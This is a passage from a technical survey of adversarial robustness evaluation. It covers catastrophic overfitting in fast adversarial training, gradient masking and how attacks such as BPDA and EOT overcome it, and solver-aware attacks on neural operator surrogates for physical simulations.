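A cosine of zero means the one-step direction had become perpendicular to the direction PGD found. Finer sampling showed that the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, so the drop gave a short warning.

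A weak iterative attack would not have revealed the collapse. Accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255, but the network failed under ten steps. This may be partly because three such steps total only 6/255, less than the full budget of 8/255.

Researchers have proposed different causes for the collapse. Pan attributes it to a drift in the weights that training does not correct. He measured the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern, and attributes it to the narrow range of directions that FGSM produces. The two explanations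 are compatible, since the weights could drift because this narrow range leaves most of the perturbation budget untested.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early symptom that fits the error bound closely. Shortly before the collapse, the loss on a few training images falls under an attack meant to raise it. The linear term of an FGSM step is always positive, so the loss can fall only if the linearisation error is negative and larger in magnitude than that term, which means the linear approximation has failed for those images at that budget.

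The network can also overfit to the size of the step. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM with other budgets on a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, much as in the one-input example above. True robust accuracy can't be lower at a smaller budget, so this pattern shows that the one-step results are unreliable.

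Mehouachi and Jabari observe that catastrophic overfitting is common in ℓ∞ training and rare in ℓ2 training. In their example, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 collapsed and ℓ2 training at 32/255 did not. But a sign perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the ℓ2 budget of 32/255 (0.125). The ℓ2 training may have avoided collapse simply because its perturbations were small enough to stay within the linear range.

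Mehouachi and Jabari also consider the shape of the gradient. If a few inputs account for most of the gradient, a sign step still moves all the others by the full ε, which adds little to the linear gain but can add a lot to the approximation error. For the same ‖g‖₂ and β, a concentrated gradient has a smaller ‖g‖₁, which lowers the ℓ∞ threshold of 2‖g‖₁/(βn). They therefore choose the norm for each training step based on how concentrated the gradient is.

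### Second-order directions

When curvature matters, a tester can include it in the approximation. With H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the second-order model is:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

Under an ℓ2 budget ε, if the perturbation δ that maximizes the second-order approximation of the loss has length ε, it satisfies (λI − H)δ = g, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. The tester adjusts λ, which must be at least as large as H's largest eigenvalue, until δ has length ε. When ε is small, λ is large, so H has little effect and δ points nearly along the gradient. As ε grows, δ usually turns towards the leading eigenvector of H, which is the direction of greatest upward curvature.

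Suppose g = (1, 0.1) and H = diag(0, 4), so the loss has a small slope but strong curvature along the second input. With λ = 4.2, the solution is (0.24, 0.50), which has length 0.554 and raises the modelled loss by 0.79. A gradient step of the same length raises it by only 0.56.

The tester doesn't need to store H. Power iteration and similar methods only need products Hu, and the difference between two gradients approximates them:

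Hu ≈ [∇L(x + hu) − ∇L(x)]/h

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, all the curvature comes from softmax. The exact Hessian there is the Fisher information matrix, so the direction of greatest curvature is the Fisher direction. Exact second derivatives don't capture the kinks between pieces. In the kinked classifier, for example, the Hessian of the margin at (1, 0.5) is zero. A finite difference of gradients includes a kink's effect if the step h is large enough to cross it. With a step of 0.4 along the attack direction, the margin gradient changes from (2, −1) to (2, −5), so the margin becomes five times as sensitive to the second input.

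SORA uses this kind of difference to choose the size of a training perturbation. Let p = sign(g), and let g′ be the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ after the step. If the loss is quadratic and the slope is falling, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at:

α* = α/(1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

If the slope falls by half after a step of 0.02, for example, the best step is 0.04. If the slope doesn't fall at all, SORA uses its largest allowed step, 2ε.

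In practice, SORA is more a feedback rule than an exact solution. It fixes the numerator at 0.02, although the real step varies between pixels, and takes the slope ratio from a running average over earlier batches. It therefore needs no extra gradients, because ordinary training already computes g, and a slight extension of the backward pass gives g′.

Teymourian and colleagues tested a one-step training method with an adaptive step size that varies randomly between pixels. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images on which one-step training often collapses, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for each of two earlier one-step methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it beat the better of the two by only 1.4 points. Removing the adaptive step size lowered PathMNIST accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered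 it by just 0.2 points, which is weak support for the idea that variety in step size prevents the collapse.

### Penalising non-linearity

Another approach adds a term to the training loss that is zero when the network is locally linear. Three such penalties measure different things:

- GradAlign penalises 1 minus the cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point within the budget.
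- Curvature regularisation penalises the squared length of the difference between the gradient at x and the gradient a short step away.
- ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, and penalises the squared gap between the third point's loss and the value that a straight line would predict.

GradAlign ignores changes in the gradient's length, so it would not penalise a gradient that shrank to a tenth of its length without turning. Curvature regularisation penalises such changes but measures them only a short distance from x. ELLE needs no input gradients, and the points it compares can be far apart, so it can detect a dip that a one-step attack jumps over. In the one-input example, the margins at t = 0 and t = 1 are both 1, so a straight line between them gives 1 at the midpoint, but the true margin there is −1.

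Mehouachi and Jabari's equation helps explain why GradAlign works. If the gradient has the same direction at x and at the end of the first step, that step solves the equation, so repeating it changes nothing. One-step training then uses perturbations close to those that many steps would find. However, the GradAlign penalty requires derivatives of gradients. Teymourian and colleagues report that the ELLE penalty avoided the collapse on their harder datasets but took considerably more time or memory than SORA.

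The same quantities can serve as diagnostics. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, the cosine between the gradients at the start and end of a training perturbation. If a step of size α along p turns the gradient by a small angle θ, then:

1 − PertAlign ≈ ½θ², with θ ≈ α‖(Hp)⊥‖/‖g‖

Here (Hp)⊥ is the part of Hp perpendicular to g. In one FGSM training run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A tester can compute the same cosine for a finished network with two backward passes per input. In the kinked classifier, the cosine is 0.75 for a step of 0.4, which clearly indicates a problem, but it misses the failure at a step of 0.2, where it is 1 even though the gradient is already the wrong direction.

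### Where a linear estimate still works

Linear estimates can still be useful at the distances where attacks succeed. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) use one in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* to choose which wrong classes a targeted attack should try. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT takes the 100 highest, divides the gap between each one's logit and the predicted class's logit by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients, and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios.

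This ratio is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary with each class. In the three-class example used for the Fisher direction, ranking by logits puts rival A first, but MALT puts rival B first because its estimated distance is 0.92, compared with 1.67 for A. DeepFool applies the same rule at every step, whereas MALT applies it once, at the original input, and then runs Auto-PGD.

Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. It succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on some where AutoAttack failed. For two of the ImageNet images where only MALT succeeded, the target classes that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest logits, so AutoAttack had never targeted them.

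They also report that MALT is five times faster. The figures below show how many passes each attack makes for one image when run in full, with forward and backward passes counted separately.

| Procedure | Passes |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack: untargeted Auto-PGD | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted Auto-PGD | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack | 2,727 |
| AutoAttack: Square, a random search without gradients | 5,000 |
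| AutoAttack in total | 9,727 |
| MALT | 1,900 |

MALT's ranking adds 100 passes to a targeted attack. MALT saves computation overall by leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks, which better targets made unnecessary on these networks. One of the three, Square, is in AutoAttack partly to handle networks with misleading gradients, and MALT would have no substitute for it on such a network.

To explain why the ranking works, Melamed and colleagues distinguish three scales. A ReLU network is exactly linear very close to an input and highly non-linear over long distances. They argue that it is almost linear at the scale in between, the typical distance of an adversarial example, meaning that the gradient changes by much less than its own length. They measured this change on two robust networks and found that it was very small along random directions.

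They also prove a version for two-layer networks. It assumes that the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and that training changes only the first layer. Gradient descent then never alters the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the data, so that part keeps its random starting values. For perturbations perpendicular to the data, the network therefore behaves essentially like a random one, and its gradient changes slowly when there are many inputs and hidden units. The theorem requires a smooth activation function whose slope never falls to zero, which excludes ReLU.

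MALT's success is good evidence that the tested networks are approximately linear, but MALT can succeed even when the linear estimate is quite inaccurate. The estimate only has to place one vulnerable class among the first nine, and it could be wrong by half for every class and still rank them correctly. Auto-PGD then recomputes the gradient 100 times as it moves the input toward the target class, whereas FGSM relies on a single gradient for the whole perturbation. The tested networks had already held up well against multi-step attacks, so the result doesn't extend to networks that one-step training has made less linear.

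## When the gradient hides a weakness

Gradient masking occurs when harmful perturbations exist but the gradient gives an attack no useful direction for finding them, usually because the software returns a value that is zero, undefined, random or wrong. An attack can then run for thousands of steps, find nothing and make a fragile network look robust. Taking shorter steps helps when the loss is curved, because the gradient is correct where the tester computes it and becomes inaccurate as the input moves, but it doesn't help when the gradient is masked.

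Some researchers also apply the term "gradient masking" to networks whose training has distorted the loss surface, as in catastrophic overfitting. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes masking unavoidable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) contrasts masking, which only changes the direction of the gradient, with real robustness, which moves the class boundary away from the input.

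### Saturated cross-entropy

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁), where p₂ is the probability of the wrong class. If the correct logit leads by Δ, p₂ = 1/(1 + e^Δ), which is close to e^−Δ when Δ is large. In exact arithmetic, a tiny p₂ would not affect an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient. But a 32-bit floating-point number loses precision below 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ and cannot hold a positive value smaller than 1.40 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

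| Logit gap | p₂ | Effect of 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | the gradient is nearly exact |
| 30 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | p₁ rounds to 1, and the ∇z₁ term disappears |
| 95 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴² | p₂ also loses most of its digits, or becomes zero on some hardware |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | p₂ underflows to zero, and the whole gradient vanishes |

At a gap of 110, backpropagation multiplies every later derivative by zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a sign step leaves the input unchanged.

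The gradient can be wrong well before it vanishes. Suppose we multiply both logits of the two-input classifier by 20. At (1, 0.5) they are 40 and 10, a gap of 30. The exact gradient is p₂(−40, 20), whose signs give the best ℓ∞ direction, (−1, 1). Once p₁ rounds to 1, the computed gradient is p₂(0, 20), so each step changes only x₂. With a budget of 0.6, a search from the original input stops at (1, 1.1), where the logit for class 1 is still 18 higher than the logit for class 2. The perturbation (−0.6, 0.6) would have changed the class.

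### Losses that don't saturate

Dividing all the logits by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged but can restore the gradient. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Without rescaling, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After they divided the logits by a large enough constant, the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy.

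A tester can also replace the loss. The gradient of the negative margin is ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y, where i is the strongest wrong class. It contains no probabilities, so it is as usable at a gap of 110 as at a gap of 1. It still grows and shrinks with the logits, however, and an extreme rescaling could in principle mask it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

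Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 110, 0 and −50, with the first class correct, the loss is −110/160 ≈ −0.69. It stays the same if we add a constant to all three logits or divide them all by 100. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong.

For a targeted attack, the numerator becomes z_y − z_t, where t is the target class. If the target had the third-highest logit, the numerator would equal the denominator and the loss would be stuck at −1. The targeted version therefore replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits.

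On Croce and Hein's 43 networks, switching Auto-PGD from the margin loss to DLR lowered average robust accuracy by about 0.9 points, to 48.53%. DLR's main advantage was reliability, since on individual networks the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step. While the prediction is still correct, they bound the relative error in the most important part of the gradient by:

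e/(c(1 − p)‖∇(z₍₂₎ − z₍₁₎)‖)

Here c is the factor that multiplies the logits, p is the top class's probability after scaling, and e is the precision of the number format (2⁻²³ for 32 bits). The method sets c to the value that maximizes c(1 − p). With two classes, this means scaling the gap between the logits to 1.28, whatever it was before. An earlier version of the method always scaled the gap to 1, which gives 97% of the maximum. This explains why the two versions' results differ by less than 0.2 points on every network tested.

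The bound treats rounding error as a fixed amount. That is appropriate for 1 − p, where the computer subtracts two nearly equal numbers, but it overstates the error in a small probability such as 10⁻³⁰, which a 32-bit floating-point number can store to about seven significant digits.

Yu and colleagues tested the loss on 30 defended networks with 100 steps of PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, apparently the one from Croce and Hein's rescaling test, robust accuracy was 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.12% with the tested loss. The plain margin loss did just as well, at 40.07%. On the other 29 networks, the tested loss improved on cross-entropy by less than four percentage points.

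Rounding probably doesn't explain most of those smaller gains. At a logit gap of 2, for example, it changes 1 − p by less than one part in a million. Rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which could improve an attack even in exact arithmetic.

### Preprocessing without a usable derivative

Some defences transform the input before it reaches the network, for instance by rounding pixel values or compressing the image. Rounding is a staircase function whose derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation through it gives no useful gradient.

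Suppose the two-input classifier first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. Rounding leaves the input (1, 0.5) unchanged but makes the computed gradient zero. The perturbation (−0.6, 0.6) still changes the class because it moves the input to (0.4, 1.1), where the margin is −0.3.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the real preprocessing on the forward pass and replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If the preprocessing g returns roughly its input, the smooth function can be the identity, so the tester computes the network's ordinary gradient at g(x). In the rounding example, this recovers the margin's gradient, (2, −1). BPDA gradients are only approximate, so the attack may need more steps. Using the smooth function on both passes would attack a different network, and they found that this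 worked far less well or not at all.

Thermometer encoding needs a less obvious substitute. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, this cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that used the encoding from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%.

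Other defences "purify" the input by running a generative model over it many times. Backpropagating through all the repetitions is like differentiating a very deep network, so the gradient can vanish or explode. A substitute for the backward pass often works here too. The attacker can also write the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, and search over z.

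Sometimes the derivative exists but the code computes it incorrectly. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues found such errors in attacks on diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model removes noise from the image in stages.

### Randomised inference

A network that adds noise, drops units or resizes the image at random has a different gradient on every pass. Athalye and colleagues average over the randomness, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation and L the loss, then:

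∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

The tester estimates the right-hand side by averaging the gradients from k passes. Suppose each pass returns the true average gradient plus independent random noise that is perpendicular to it and r times as long. The cosine between the estimate and the true average gradient is then about 1/√(1 + r²/k). With r = 5, the cosine is 0.20 for one pass, 0.53 for ten and 0.71 for 25.

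Averaging the gradient over ten passes at each attack step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning, a defence that drops units at random. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Because a random defence may classify the same image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next, the tester has to define a successful attack. When Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy was still below 10%.

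The attack has to average gradients over newly drawn random transformations. One defence randomly resizes and pads images. Its developers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to zero. Averaging multiplies the computation an attack needs, but they argue that slowing an attack doesn't make a defence more robust.

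Randomness doesn't always mask the gradient. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that PGD without averaging was highly effective against ensembles that pick a member at random, when the members had only ordinary training. The members shared an architecture, so perturbations computed for one also worked against the others.

### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues developed these repairs for a review of defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They examined the nine defences whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the attack limits stated in each paper. The table shows four of the seven, without adversarial training.

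| Defence | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% | ramp on the backward pass |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | over 60% for the strongest | 0% | identity on the backward pass, averaging |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | averaging |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | 46% | 9% | substitute on the backward pass |

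Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, another purifier, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. One of the other six was a method for detecting perturbed images, which its developers had not intended as a defence. It failed even against an attacker who ignored the detector and made the network misclassify images with high confidence. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness their developers had claimed.

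### Masking in recent classifiers

Gradient masking remains common in tests of image classifiers, and it can occur in networks that have no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned US ballots. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero on the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images.

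They then ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with the margin loss, because the DLR loss needs at least three classes. The table gives the robust accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks, one of which was also trained on ambiguous marks.

| ℓ∞ budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, margin | Ambiguous marks too, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks too, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
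| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy at that budget can only mean that the attack failed. The first network withstood every attack tried at small budgets, so masking distorted its results only at larger ones, while the second network was fragile at every budget.

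Mahmood and colleagues trace the zero gradients to number formats. In one of their examples, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which puts the wrong class's probability at 3 × 10⁻⁴³. A 32-bit number can represent this value only at reduced precision, but it can represent it, and the gradient was still zero. A similar image whose logits differed by 36.6 gave a non-zero gradient. The correct class's probability also rounds to 1 there in 32-bit arithmetic, so half of the gradient should be missing.

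They believe they are the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers. Biggio and colleagues' PDF detectors, which also had no defence, were arguably an earlier case.

New defences still have this problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. For one of them, replacing the gradient with random noise barely changed the measured robustness, which is strong evidence that the gradient contained no useful information for the attack. According to Auto-ART, Li and colleagues found that some hyperparameter settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, also cause masking and inflate its results.

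### Signs of a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, each of which contradicts something that should hold for a well-functioning attack.

| Sign | Why it shouldn't happen |
|---|---|
| Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses | A useful gradient points to errors that random draws would rarely hit |
| Transferred or other black-box perturbations do more harm than direct ones | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
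| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | The attacker could swap the input for one from another class |
| A larger budget doesn't cause more errors | It includes every perturbation that the smaller budget allows |
| One step does more harm than many | The longer search should do at least as well, unless it gets stuck |

For the random search, they suggest at least 100,000 draws per input. Transferred perturbations could have exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding in its developers' own results, where perturbations from another network lowered accuracy to 67% and the direct attack lowered it only to 80%. The ballot networks fail the third and fourth tests. Cinà and colleagues point out that a success rate at a single budget would hide both failures.

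These signs show that an attack has failed but not why. In the one-input ReLU example, the gradient at the original input is exactly right, but a gradient search starting there misses the misclassification that about 7% of random draws find.

Plotting the loss around an input can help to show why the gradient hides a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for an image classifier that randomly preprocesses its input, and found a surface full of spikes. With the randomness fixed, the surface became much smoother but still had a pronounced local minimum, so randomness was only part of the problem.

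Another check compares the computed gradient with slopes estimated from small changes to the input. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, ran this check on an ImageNet network along ten random directions per image and found mismatches of about 0.001 to 0.01. The gradient's median length was 1.67, so by the √d law the slope along a random direction would typically be only about 0.004. The mismatches are therefore reassuring only if they are expressed as fractions of the slope. A comparison along the gradient itself would be more sensitive.

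Even a perfect match shows only that the derivative is correct, and a correct derivative can still hide a weakness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports strong gradient masking in networks with a fully differentiable front end, which have no step that would break backpropagation.

### What passing the tests fails to prove

A network can pass all five tests even when its apparent robustness comes from masking. For example, the classifier with logits multiplied by 20 passes the unlimited-budget test. The gradient search from the original input misses harmful perturbations at budgets between 0.5 and about 0.67, so the robustness curve overstates robustness in that range. At larger budgets, the attack succeeds because changing x₂ alone narrows the gap enough for the missing half of the gradient to return.

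Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a real case in parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. The method showed none of the five signs in its developers' tests, which Popovic and colleagues rely on. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, for adversarially trained ResNet50 networks with and without noise in the weights.

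| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of PGD | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| Ten steps of PGD, averaging 25 gradients per step | not needed | 44.50% |

The noise appeared to add almost ten points of robustness, but when the attack averaged over the noise, the network was over six points less robust than the one without it. The other versions tested also lost their advantage under averaged PGD.

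The five signs probably failed to reveal this because the masking was only partial. A noisy gradient that still points roughly the right way weakens an attack without stopping it. More steps and larger budgets still help, and an unlimited budget still brings accuracy to zero. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats masking as a matter of degree and criticises existing tests for giving mostly yes-or-no answers.

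Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. They also ask testers to design an adaptive attack after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the standard tests but expect that the tests would still miss some cases. As of 2026, *Auto-ART* finds no single procedure that handles deterministic systems, randomised systems, multimodal models and AI agents.

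## Worst cases for networks that forecast or simulate

Some networks output a field of numbers, such as a temperature map or the solution of a differential equation, instead of a class. Engineers use them as fast substitutes for numerical solvers, which compute the solution step by step. Many of these substitutes are neural operators, networks that take a function as input (for example, the initial state of a fluid) and return another function (its state some time later).

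Testing a network that forecasts or simulates differs from testing a classifier in two ways. First, the output has no class boundary, so the tester must choose an error threshold to define a minimal perturbation. Second, a small perturbation can change the correct output. A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a slightly faster flow into a pipe changes the pressure along the whole pipe. A large change in the output can therefore be correct, and an unchanged output can be wrong.

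### Three measures of harm

Let F be the network and G the solver. Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, distinguishes three objectives that an attack can maximise:

- output change, ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, compares the network's new output with its old one;
- fixed-answer error, ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖, compares the new output with the solver's answer for the original input;
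- rerun error, ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖, compares the new output with a solver rerun on the perturbed input.

Bred vectors and Arnoldi singular vectors are perturbations meant to produce a large output change. Using the fixed-answer error means treating G(x) like a class label that the perturbation cannot alter. If the network matched the solver perfectly, the rerun error would be zero for every perturbation, but the output change and the fixed-answer error could still be large.

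Sun judges damage by the rerun error in every case. That is right when the perturbation is a real change in the system. If a sensor gives a false reading, however, the system itself has not changed and the correct answer is still G(x). The fixed-answer error then measures the practical harm, but it combines two causes:

F(x + δ) − G(x) = [F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)] + [G(x + δ) − G(x)]

The first bracket is the network's error at the perturbed input. The second is the error an exact solver would make with the same perturbed input. Switching from the network to the solver would remove only the first error.

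### The error operator and its directions

The error operator is the network minus the solver, E(x) = F(x) − G(x). Let e be its value at the original input, and let J_F and J_G be the Jacobians of the network and the solver, so that the Jacobian of E is J_E = J_F − J_G. Under linearisation, the three differences become:

F(x + δ) − F(x) ≈ J_Fδ

F(x + δ) − G(x) ≈ e + J_Fδ

F(x + δ) − G(x + δ) ≈ e + J_Eδ

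Half the squared length of the last one is:

½‖e‖² + (J_Eᵀe)·δ + ½‖J_Eδ‖²

For a small ℓ2 budget, the linear term dominates, so the rerun error grows fastest along the error gradient, J_Eᵀe, and the fixed-answer error grows fastest along J_Fᵀe. The output change has no linear term, so it grows fastest along the leading singular vector of J_F.

The leading singular vector of J_E maximises only the quadratic term. It changes the error field as much as possible, but if that change is perpendicular to e, a small perturbation barely increases the error's magnitude. The error gradient is close to this singular vector only when e lies mainly along the corresponding output direction, or when the largest singular value, σ₁, is much larger than the rest. The singular vector is the better choice when e is close to zero or the perturbation budget ε is large, roughly when ε exceeds 2‖J_Eᵀe‖/σ₁².

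Suppose a linear network has J_F = diag(3, 1), the solver has J_G = diag(4, −1), and the current error is e = (0.3, 0.1). Then J_E = diag(−1, 2). The table shows the effect of a perturbation of length 0.1 in each direction.

| Direction | Unit vector | Output change | Fixed-answer error | Rerun error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Leading singular vector of J_F | (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
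| Gradient of fixed-answer error | (0.99, 0.11) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Error gradient | (−0.83, 0.55) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Leading singular vector of J_E | (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The two directions computed without the solver's response make the network more accurate. The network's first output is 0.3 too high, and it responds less strongly to the first input than the solver does. Raising that input therefore raises the solver's output by more than the network's, which narrows the gap. With a budget of 1 instead of 0.1, the singular vector of J_E gives a rerun error of 2.12, compared with 1.66 for the error gradient.

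### Attacks that include the solver

Sun tested these objectives on Fourier neural operators, which process their input as a sum of waves, for three standard equations. For the Burgers equation, which describes a one-dimensional flow with viscosity, the attack changes the initial velocity at 1,024 points. The table gives the mean squared rerun error, in units of 10⁻⁴, on 50 inputs after 100 attack steps. This error was 1.02 without perturbation.

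| What the search maximises | ε = 0.125 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fixed-answer error | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Error against the nearest of 20,000 stored solutions | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.80 |
| Rerun error, ignoring the solver's derivative | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Rerun error, with the solver's derivative | 1.28 | 2.73 | 7.09 |

As expected, the search for rerun error does best on rerun error. Surprisingly, three of the other searches left the network slightly more accurate than before, as in the linear example. A tester who relied on them would have concluded that the network withstood every budget.

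Rerunning the solver at each step did not help unless the attack also used the solver's derivative. Without it, the search follows J_Fᵀe, and its first step is the same as for the fixed-answer error. The search pushes the network's output away from the solver's current answer without accounting for how that answer will also change.

The other two equations gave a similar result. The Darcy flow equation describes steady flow through porous ground, and the attack switches cells on an 85 × 85 map between two permeabilities. With up to 875 switches, about 12% of the cells, the full search reached an error of 0.087, compared with 0.035 for the best alternative. Another alternative maximised the physics residual, the amount by which the output violates the equation. This method needs no solver, but it reached an error of only 0.026. It also could not be used for the other two networks, because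 they output only a final state, which gives no time derivative to check.

The Navier–Stokes test perturbed the initial swirl of a two-dimensional fluid on a 256 × 256 grid, with 50 steps and 20 inputs.

| What the search maximises | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 60 | 69 | 114 | 168 |
| Fixed-answer error | 60 | 61 | 68 | 86 |
| Rerun error, with the solver's derivative | 127 | 187 | 277 | 325 |

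At the largest budget, a version that dropped part of the solver's derivative did slightly better, with an average of 330. A more accurate gradient doesn't guarantee a stronger attack far from the original input. The update rule also mattered. Replacing the whole perturbation at each step with a full-length one along the current gradient worked well on Burgers. In a check on three Navier–Stokes inputs, however, it reached an error of 85, compared with 255 for adding small steps. Mehouachi and Jabari's condition for such replacements to converge is that the budget is small relative to the curvature, which probably isn't true for those inputs.

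Sun also compared two measures of robustness, the length of the error gradient and σ₁. For the Darcy networks, σ₁ was badly misleading.

| How the network was trained | Rise in error under attack (10⁻⁶) | Length of error gradient (10⁻⁵) | σ₁ of J_E (10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.68 | 9.29 | 1.27 |
| Random perturbations, solver rerun | 4.82 | 12.36 | 1.90 |
| Attacks on output change | 3.93 | 9.92 | 1.82 |
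| Attacks on rerun error | 1.70 | 6.16 | 2.35 |

The network with the lowest σ₁ was the easiest to attack, and the one with the highest σ₁ was the hardest. Ranking the networks by error gradient correctly identifies the most robust one, but puts the ordinary network ahead of two that resisted attacks better. The attacks and the derivative calculations used different inputs, which may explain some of the mismatch.

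The plausibility constraints in these experiments are weak. For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, the budget limits only the size of the perturbation. The initial states used in training are smooth, but the most harmful perturbations were visibly made of shorter waves than the others. In the Burgers tests, viscosity alone would shrink a wave of length 0.1 to about 2% of its height by the final time, so a network that keeps such waves in its prediction is wrong, though on inputs that were rare in its training data. A solver on a fixed grid is also least accurate for short waves, and rerunning it on a finer grid would show how much of the disagreement between network and solver comes from solver error. The Darcy attack keeps every cell at one of the two allowed values, but it can scatter isolated cells across a map whose natural patches are connected.

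### Changing a few inputs of a reactor model

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that simulate a heat exchanger of the kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs (the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall) and predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The networks' errors on ordinary test inputs were between 1.3% and 1.5%.

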